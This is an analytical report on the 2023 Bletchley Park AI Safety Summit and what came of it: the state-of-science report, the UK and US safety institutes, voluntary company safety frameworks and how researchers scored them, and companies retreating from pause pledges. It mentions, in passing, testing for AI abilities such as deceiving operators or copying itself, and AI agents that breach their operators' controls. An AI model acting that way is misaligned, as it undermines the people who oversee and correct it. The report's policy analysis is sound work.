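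Leading academics were to write the report, with advice from a panel representing the countries at the summit and other partners. The academics would summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research, but would not do new research or recommend policies or regulations. Sunak's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments.

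The ban on recommendations made it easier for countries with very different policies to support the report, but it also meant that a government could accept every finding and do nothing. The report was still one of the summit's most definite promises. Participants named the person in charge, described the task and set the next summit as the deadline, so anyone would be able to see whether the report had appeared.

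The other countries agreed to do less. Sunak said every country had committed to nominating experts, but the written statement commits them only to "support" the report, without specifying how. The statement lists China and Mexico among the countries represented, though Mexico is not on the Declaration's list.

### The UK AI Safety Institute

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute in Sunak's speech of 26 October and launched it at the summit. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that the UK had announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It had three main functions:

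- evaluate advanced AI systems
- carry out and encourage basic research on AI safety
- exchange information with governments, companies, academics and the public.

The evaluations were to cover four areas. Testers would look at whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, how it might affect society (for instance, through biased outputs), and how well its safeguards withstood attack. They would also look for abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other computers.

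A government institute has an advantage over private testers in checking whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, because the tests can require secret information about weapons that governments cannot share freely. The institute is also under no commercial pressure to release a model quickly.

But the institute had no power to stop a release. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and it does not aim to declare any system safe. That limit is sensible, because testers may miss something a model can do. It means a company should not present an evaluation by the institute as a safety certificate.

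The institute depended on companies for access to their models. Leading companies had already pledged priority access to the taskforce, and the government said it "will seek" the same for the institute. This did not oblige the companies to agree, and the founding paper gave the institute no way to compel a company that refused.

The government said it would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. It also promised the institute priority access to publicly funded computing power. The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the models due in 2024. At the summit, the US also announced its own AI safety institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris said would put NIST's risk management framework into practice, Axios reported.

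### The emerging processes paper

A few days before the summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of what a frontier developer could do to make its models safer. It sets out nine processes, divided into 42 practices.

| Process | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Set limits on risk in advance, and prepare to pause if safeguards are not ready |
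| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Let independent experts test a model before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Give the government details of a model before and during training |
| Security controls | 8 | Protect model weights from theft |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | 3 | Give outsiders a clear way to report a flaw |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks that are hard to remove |
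| Research on the risks of AI | 4 | Publish findings unless doing so might cause harm |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Be ready to withdraw a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data for material that could make a model dangerous |

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The government recommends giving outside evaluators enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and the means to train the model further. Otherwise they may learn only that the model refuses dangerous requests, not what it could do if someone removed the safeguards.

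The first process, responsible capability scaling, is a procedure for deciding whether to continue as models become more powerful. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals break into computer networks. It would:

1. Assess the risk before training the model, partly by testing earlier ones.
2. Define a threshold that independent observers could check, such as the model breaking into a well-protected test network without human help.
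3. Set a lower warning level, so that a sudden improvement would be less likely to carry the model past the threshold before anyone had prepared for it.
4. Commit in advance to safeguards, for instance stricter protection of the weights and identity checks on customers.
5. If the model reaches the threshold, tell the government, apply the safeguards and assess the risk that remains.
6. If the safeguards are not ready, pause training or restrict access until they are.

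Each developer chooses its own threshold, as organizations do with risk tolerance under NIST's framework. The government suggests consulting outsiders and using external checks, but it admits that no set of tests is likely to detect every risk reliably.

The paper is much more detailed than the Declaration but commits nobody to anything. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and called the list "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It also warned that some ideas might be technically infeasible or undesirable. A company could adopt only the easiest practices and still truthfully say that it had drawn on the paper.

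### The companies' safety policies

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Seven did, and the UK government collected the policies on 27 October in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023). A government press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed only six, omitting Inflection. Mistral AI and xAI joined the testing statement a few days later but were not among the seven.

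The government "requested" the policies, so a company could refuse, and each company that replied chose its own wording. A published policy gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but none of the summit's texts prevented companies from changing their policies or provided for checks on whether they followed them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared six of the policies with the 42 practices. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people checked each score. A company received two points for each practice its policy clearly met, one for each it might have met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84.

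| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data or the one on preparing for the worst cases of misuse. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers thought that practice might be too vague.

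The comparison helps identify gaps, but the percentages are a poor measure of safety. The reviewers scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, and gave every practice the same weight. The seven practices on capability scaling were worth 14 of the 84 points, so a company with no thresholds and no plan to pause could have scored 83%, slightly more than Anthropic, by meeting all the other practices.

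Some of the gaps may also reflect what the government asked for. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says the September request covered seven areas, but the government's published list has nine. The government describes two of the nine, on misuse and training data, as additions to what companies had already promised in July. If it added them after sending its request, the companies had less time to prepare answers on them. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, where the reviewers thought it had misread the question as covering only user data.

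## How did the summit relate to the existing principles for trustworthy AI?

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments kept the vocabulary of the earlier principles but focused on the dangers of the most capable models, which most of those principles barely address. They also left out some of what the earlier texts offer people harmed by AI.

### What governments kept, added and left out

The phrase "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" appears twice in the declaration, and all three adjectives were already in official use. The OECD Recommendation in force when the summit met called for "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" and for "responsible stewardship" of it.

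The declaration's list of issues that need attention is just as familiar. It includes human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. It also includes "regulation" and "ethics", which are not properties of an AI system. The declaration doesn't define any of these terms or name the documents that do. A developer who wanted to know what explainability requires could follow the OECD, which wants the people affected by an output to understand it, or NIST, which uses the term to mean an account of the mechanism behind the output.

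NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of its risk framework that sets out the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, treats safety as one part of trustworthiness. The governments at Bletchley Park reversed this relationship, saying they want AI to be safe "in such a way as to be" trustworthy.

The table compares the declaration with the two earlier lists. The OECD column uses the 2019 text because the OECD didn't add its clauses on overriding a system and on intentional misuse until 2024.

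| Subject | OECD Recommendation, 2019 text | NIST's characteristics, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Non-discrimination and equality | Fair, with harmful bias managed | On the list of issues |
| Privacy | Respect for privacy and data protection | Privacy-enhanced | On the list |
| Explanation | Plain information on the factors and logic behind an outcome | Explainable and interpretable | On the list |
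| Human oversight | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | People can intervene or shut the system down (under safety) | On the list, as "appropriate human oversight" |
| Accountability | AI actors answer for the system's proper functioning | Accountable and transparent | On the list, with a request that developers account for their plans on harmful capabilities |
| Accuracy and reliability | The system functions appropriately | Valid and reliable, the base for the rest | Absent |
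| Security of the system itself | Robust and secure throughout its life | Secure and resilient | Absent; cybersecurity appears only as an area of risk |
| Dangerous capabilities | Absent | Absent | A main subject, especially in biotechnology and cybersecurity |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent by name, though shutdown would help | One of two named sources of substantial risk |
| Scale of harm | No unreasonable safety risk | Risks of serious injury or death come first | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
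| Testing | Risk management in every phase | Ongoing testing or monitoring | Developers' responsibility; the separate testing statement adds "before and after" deployment |
| Remedy | People can challenge an outcome | Transparency as a condition of redress | Absent |

The G7's Hiroshima code already covered most of the additions, so they were new only compared with the older texts. The new elements at Bletchley Park were the wider group of governments, including China's, and the plan in the UK government's testing statement for governments to take part in the tests.

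The declaration's lack of a remedy for people wronged by AI systems matters more than its other gaps. Under the OECD's text, they should at least be able to challenge the outcome. NIST offers them less, but notes that redress often depends on transparency. The declaration calls for transparency only about plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, which is useful to a safety researcher but of almost no use to someone who has lost a benefit because of a system's decision.

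In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered on the first day of the summit, Harris (2023) described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. His case involves two of the declaration's gaps, accuracy and the right to challenge a decision. An accurate system would have left him on the plan, and a challenge might have put him back on it.

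Governments named neither the OECD text nor the UNESCO text. They could answer that both remained in place and that a short declaration did not need to repeat them, but the omission makes that answer less convincing.

### Standards and codes in the Chair's Summary

The UK government did name them in the Chair's Summary, its own account of the discussions. By that account:

- Several countries welcomed the coming review of the OECD Recommendation.
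- Countries recognised UNESCO's Recommendation as having "the broadest current international applicability".
- The UK and others welcomed the G7's Hiroshima principles and code, and participants expected these to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI".
- The UK and others also welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty covering AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

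The UK and others supported an open, consensus-based system for technical standards, and the summary mentions ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Participants also wanted national approaches to be interoperable, so that different countries' rules can work together. A developer might then run one set of tests and use the results in several markets. Many participants added that this does not require complete uniformity, and nobody had to give up their own framework. The frameworks they described included the EU's AI Act, the US executive order issued that week and China's governance framework.

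These endorsements are weaker than they look because the chair wrote the summary, and the countries did not negotiate it line by line as they would a declaration. Phrases such as "the UK and other countries" also do not show which countries agreed. China, for example, is not in the G7, and the summary could have read the same even if its delegates had rejected the G7 code as a baseline for Chinese developers.

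The summary records agreement on one demanding point, that common international standards for safety should be "scientifically measurable". The standards available at the time contained little that could be measured scientifically. ISO/IEC 42001, published a month later, lets each organisation set its own limits. In the testing statement, governments said only that outside evaluations should take account of established international standards "where possible".

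Wider participation in writing new standards would not be easy either. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations, reports that people at events before the summit complained that barriers to joining standards development can be high and the landscape hard to navigate.

### More ambitious policies that participants put off

The Chair's Summary lists eight subjects for later summits. Three of them would have given the principles much more force.

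Several participants suggested putting voluntary commitments "on a legal or regulatory footing in due course". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the chairs' notes on eight roundtables, records a similar conclusion from the session on developers' safety policies, that company policies are "just the baseline" and do not replace regulation. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, compared the companies' presentations to schoolchildren marking their own homework. She did not want voluntary commitments to be "the endgame".

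The British government repeated Sunak's argument against rushing to legislate when it answered MPs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit Debate* (2023), a copy of the Commons record. Donelan later confirmed to a parliamentary committee that she expected no AI bill in that legislative session.

Another suggestion was to presume that a model is dangerous until someone proves it safe. Governments might apply this rule to existing models, or only to models that reach certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before deployment. The rule would decide cases where the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers have four weeks to find out whether a new model can help design a toxin, and their results are inconclusive. The developer would have to wait under this rule, but could release the model under the summit's testing statement because nobody had shown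 it to be dangerous.

Participants at the scientists' roundtable also wanted the burden of proof to stay with vendors. At the time, there was no agreement on what should happen even after a clear result. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, welcomed government access to models but told PoliticsHome that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

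No test can prove a model safe in every use, so a strict version of the presumption would keep every model off the market. A workable rule needs a standard of proof. The third suggestion could supply one for some systems by having governments set limits on how often a machine may "fail or surprise", measured in an observable and reproducible way.

Such limits require a lot of testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is roughly 0.05. That is feasible for software that reads forms, provided the test forms resemble the real ones. Such testing is much less informative about misuse, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can use it repeatedly.

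Participants also discussed government testing early in a training run, an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, open-source models, interference in elections, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and harms. In the session on loss of control, they mentioned a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development.

### The dispute over present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. Three British groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights.

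The signatories made two main complaints. They thought the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or facing unfair loan profiling because of their postcode. They also wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI", and that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for them.

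The guest list supports only part of the second complaint. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which names the organisations attending, has 46 entries under academia and civil society and 40 under industry and related bodies. The list includes at least two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. It also includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study harm from systems already in use.

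Civil society was represented at the summit, but many of the 46 are universities and none is a trade union. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, which all signed the letter, are also missing. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States.

The government deliberately left unions out of the summit. On 26 October, Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about risks to workers and an invitation for the TUC by saying that the summit would focus on "frontier risks posed by the most advanced AI systems", according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers could point to 24 other events before the summit, where people raised bias, deepfakes and the effect of AI on jobs. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of expert comments from the British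 defence think tank RUSI, Stephanie Hare argued that the official preliminary events could not replace the expertise of unions and rights groups at the summit itself. Van Huffelen, who attended the summit, also wanted unions at the next one.

Both sides can find support in the documents for their view of the agenda. One of the four roundtables on risk dealt with AI's effects on society, and its participants described the risks to democracy, human rights and equality as "an existential threat". The Chair's Summary has a section on current harms, in which participants call for tackling them with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. However, the declaration's agenda for action and the new scientific report covered only frontier AI. The new institute was a partial exception, because it was also to look at biased outputs.

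The UK government's definition of AI safety included present harms. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, describes AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harm, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. This is close to Harris's view that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". By the government's definition, an unfair refusal of a loan is a safety problem, but the government left such problems to existing international and national processes.

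British officials justified a separate summit by arguing that existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or included mostly advanced economies, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The debrief lists nine countries at the summit that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

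Some existing forums did address frontier risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) acknowledges that several existing initiatives "touch upon" them, and the G7 code covered them in some detail. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that no forum brought China and a broad range of other countries together specifically to discuss these risks.

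Leaving present harms to existing processes is harder to justify, because most of those processes had produced only voluntary texts. Twelve of the summit's guests and guest organisations made this point in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which asked governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones on independent testing, redress, legal liability and sanctions. The twelve included Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on society, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The communique described action on today's problems as "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones.

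Another objection was that the concept of frontier AI let existing products escape regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who in July 2023 called a frontier model "an undefinable moving-target term". The declaration covered the leading products then on sale, but Strait's objection holds for the older and simpler software that an employer or a welfare office is likely to use.

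Some critics rejected the premise that AI could cause human extinction. Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, said that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped companies evade responsibility, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, but thought the possible consequences serious enough to justify focusing on it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. By 2026 NIST and two US security agencies were advising developers on AI agents that breach their operators' controls. Loss of control in that limited sense is no longer speculative, though such incidents fall far short of extinction.

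In the Chair's Summary, participants note that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones. The two are plainly compatible, and many critics would agree. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* accepts that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones, but argues that Britain did not need to promote a subject that wealthy interests were already promoting. Compatible agendas can still compete for ministers' limited time and money. These two also overlap more than the argument at the time suggested. Independent testing and binding rules appear both in the communique and among the policies that participants deferred.

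### One model in two products

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a test of a model with an assessment of a deployed system. Suppose a developer licenses one language model to two customers. A publisher builds it into an app that copies recipes from photographs, and a benefits office uses it to read applicants' incomes from their forms.

Capability testers want to know what the model could do in the wrong hands, such as help someone break into a computer network. They need to test it only once, because both customers have the same model. If it can help with a break-in, the recipes and benefit claims don't change that finding. The developer has to protect the weights from theft and control who gets access.

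Assessors of a deployed system start with what it is used for. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 2% of the pages it reads. In 10,000 recipes, that is 200 mistakes, most of which a cook will notice or come to no serious harm from. The same error rate in 10,000 benefit applications leaves 200 people with the wrong income on file, and some of them may be unable to pay their rent. How many suffer depends on factors outside the model, such as whether caseworkers check the figures and whether applicants can see and correct them.

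The average error rate may also hide differences between groups of applicants. If 2,000 applicants fill in their forms by hand and the model misreads 8% of those, but only 0.5% of the 8,000 typed forms, 160 of the 200 mistakes affect people who write by hand. Many of them may be elderly or have no computer. A capability test would not reveal this difference, because it depends on who applies to that office and how. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued before the summit that risks depend "intimately" on where people deploy a system, and that systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting. NIST likewise wants organisations to base the decision to deploy on a "contextual assessment".

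The opposite mistake is just as easy. The benefits office could eliminate every misreading, give all applicants a right of appeal and still not know that the model can write malware, because nothing in its work would prompt anyone to check.

The two questions overlap because a product can make a capability easier to use. If the publisher let the app run code and browse the web, a user might be able to carry out an attack that the model could previously only describe, so the publisher would have a reason to ask for the developer's test results. The developer could not judge the benefits office's system without seeing how the staff use it and whose forms it gets wrong.

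## What became of the commitments made at Bletchley Park?

Some promises made at Bletchley Park have lasted much better than others. The science report appears regularly, and government institutes test some leading models before release, though only when the developer agrees. Most companies that made further pledges in Seoul in 2024 have published safety policies, but four of the largest have since weakened the most important part, a promise to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

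### Access to models before release

In late April 2024, nearly six months after the summit, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access for testing that they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department answered neither question, replying that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

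The companies could point out in their defence, though, that the written statement from Bletchley Park did not oblige them to hand over models before release.

Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the new US institute access to their major models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both.

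In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs had been one of the few present-day harms in the institute's original plans, so the change reduced attention to such harms, which critics in 2023 had wanted to increase.

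The US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It remained part of NIST and became the main government contact for companies that want voluntary testing. The centre has changed its name again since federal agencies adopted the term "super intelligence". None of these changes gave either institute the power to demand a model or stop a release.

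The institutes also work together through an international network. Ten countries and the EU announced their "shared ambition" to create it in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They planned to share information about models, monitor incidents and build joint tests, though they qualified most of these plans with "as appropriate". The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and, like both institutes, no longer has "safety" in its name.

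Making tests comparable is useful. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a hacking task and another gives it a hundred, the second will probably report that the model is more dangerous, and a developer could quote whichever result it preferred. But common methods only help when the institutes have a model to test, and for that they still depend on the developers.

### The science report

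The "State of the Science" report was due by the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, and Yoshua Bengio's team delivered an interim version days before it. The first full edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025. The team issued two shorter updates that autumn because the technology was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out the following February.

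Governments have mainly used the report as a common reference for their meetings. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says they resolved at Seoul to support further editions. The ten countries and the EU that planned the network also said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies, "where appropriate". Particular laws or budgets are hard to trace to the report, because the academics who write it do not recommend any.

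The 2026 edition cites research on the companies' safety policies, including assessments by the non-profits METR and SaferAI. Governments that rely on the report can therefore follow these citations to evidence on whether the companies kept their commitments.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last recorded additions on 7 February 2025.

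The commitments are voluntary. Their full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France, and to do the following:

1. Assess the risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples.
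3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by protecting model weights.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Assign responsibility and resources within the company.
7. Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
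8. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models and its compliance.

The Seoul text went considerably further than Bletchley Park, where companies had only answered a request for their policies. It had a deadline, a list of contents and a rule about when to stop. A closing note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

The companies still kept a lot of freedom. They set their own thresholds, and their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish their reasons. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company could raise the threshold, publish an explanation and release the model within days. That would defeat the purpose of the commitments, but the company could argue that its approach had evolved.

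*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of how well current forms of AI governance cope with advanced systems, concludes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and do not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum.

### Who published a policy

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy that METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted as a frontier safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute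 in Abu Dhabi.

At least two of those six were still missing more than a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and urged Mistral to publish one.

Some of the published policies left out things that the signatories had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the 12 policies for nine elements. All 12 described how the company would update its policy, but only nine of them set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight had conditions for halting deployment, and seven had conditions for halting development.

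Only the policies of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contained all three of these elements. By that count, only six of the 20 signatories had put the central parts of the Seoul commitments in writing. A more lenient count could include a few more, since METR was describing common features rather than judging compliance.

### How researchers have scored the companies

Three groups of researchers have scored the companies at different times and using different methods. The 2023 review of the policies companies published for the summit gave the highest scores.

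| Company | 2023 review of policies | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% | 1st of 9 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% | 3rd (C) |
| Meta | 48% | 21% | 4th |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% | Not included |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% | Not included |
| xAI | Not included | 16% | 7th (F) |
| Mistral AI | Not included | No policy to score | 9th (F) |

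The scores in each row are based on different standards, so the fall of more than half in Anthropic's score between 2023 and 2025 doesn't mean its policy got that much worse. The first column measures policies against the British government's suggestions to AI companies. SaferAI used a much harder standard, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed deadly risks for decades.

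In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored companies' policies rather than their conduct, and invited criticism of their method. They gave Anthropic 82%, a B, and Meta 48%, an F. Meta lost most of its points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which are harder for a company that gives its models away. Meta's score therefore reflects both the reviewers' view of open models and the quality of Meta's document.

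In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored each of the 12 published policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for the fourth, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

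A company could have scored 51% by copying the best existing answer to each criterion. That figure is more useful than the ranking because it shows how much companies could improve by adopting provisions that a competitor had already accepted. The largest gap was in governance, where the best answers would have earned 75% and the median company got 20%. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, though auditing is an established practice.

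The signatories of the Seoul text had promised thresholds that others could check, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. The companies had also promised to explain changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

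The SaferAI scores also have serious limits. The researchers assessed only what companies had written, so a careless company with a long policy could score above a careful one with a short policy. They checked whether a policy described a process, but could not tell whether the process was good. SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

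The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence included test results, research papers and companies' survey answers. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

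In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic has the best grade for safety frameworks alone, a B-, and two of the nine companies have an F. Those two also failed "existential safety", meaning plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The other seven did worse on existential safety than on frameworks, and none got more than a D+ for it.

These grades depend heavily on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Each reviewer could also decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, so they may have lost marks for practices they follow but do not publicise. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in both recent assessments, although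 one covers only documents and the other also considers behaviour. This gives some reason to think that the order at the top does not depend on one method.

### The retreat from pause pledges

The July 2026 index reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four had included conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies METR examined in March 2025. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

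Anthropic's policy shows how quickly such policies can change. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026 and three more revisions by the end of May. The Future of Life Institute calls version 3.0 a "walk-back" on pausing and wants Anthropic to reverse it.

Companies have a serious argument against pausing alone, which Anthropic made when it changed its policy. If a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, someone less careful will soon have the most advanced model, and the pause will have achieved little. This helps explain why companies might accept a rule that binds everyone but refuse to follow the same rule alone.

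But a pledge that depends on competitors can fail when people need it. If three developers each promise to pause unless a rival has released something equally dangerous, one such release, whether reckless or due to an honest mistake in testing, frees the other two to follow. The original promise was valuable because it did not depend on how competitors behaved. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to lower their standards together.

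Whether the retreat breaks the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. They allow companies' "approaches" to evolve, and companies can say that a conditional pause is a new approach. The more natural reading is that a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but must still refuse to deploy a model if it cannot keep them there. On that reading, a company willing to release such a model because a rival had done the same has abandoned part of its commitment.

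### Three accusations of broken promises

In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but published details of its safety tests only weeks later, too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model in those first weeks. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model. The commitments include "public transparency" but set no deadline for it, so Google could argue that publishing late still met them.

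The case against xAI is stronger. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company had committed in its own framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. It published one in August. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI removed these thresholds from the final version of the framework, also published in August. The removal is consistent with a company trying to avoid failing its own test, though xAI may have had other reasons for it.

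Mistral missed the February 2025 deadline altogether. When Axios asked about its failing grade in the 2026 index, the company said the method penalises open models. Mistral publishes its model weights, so customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models themselves. The complaint is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not explain the missing policy, since Meta had also released open models and did publish one. Mistral might do better to argue that its models were not at the frontier, because the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced.

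### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

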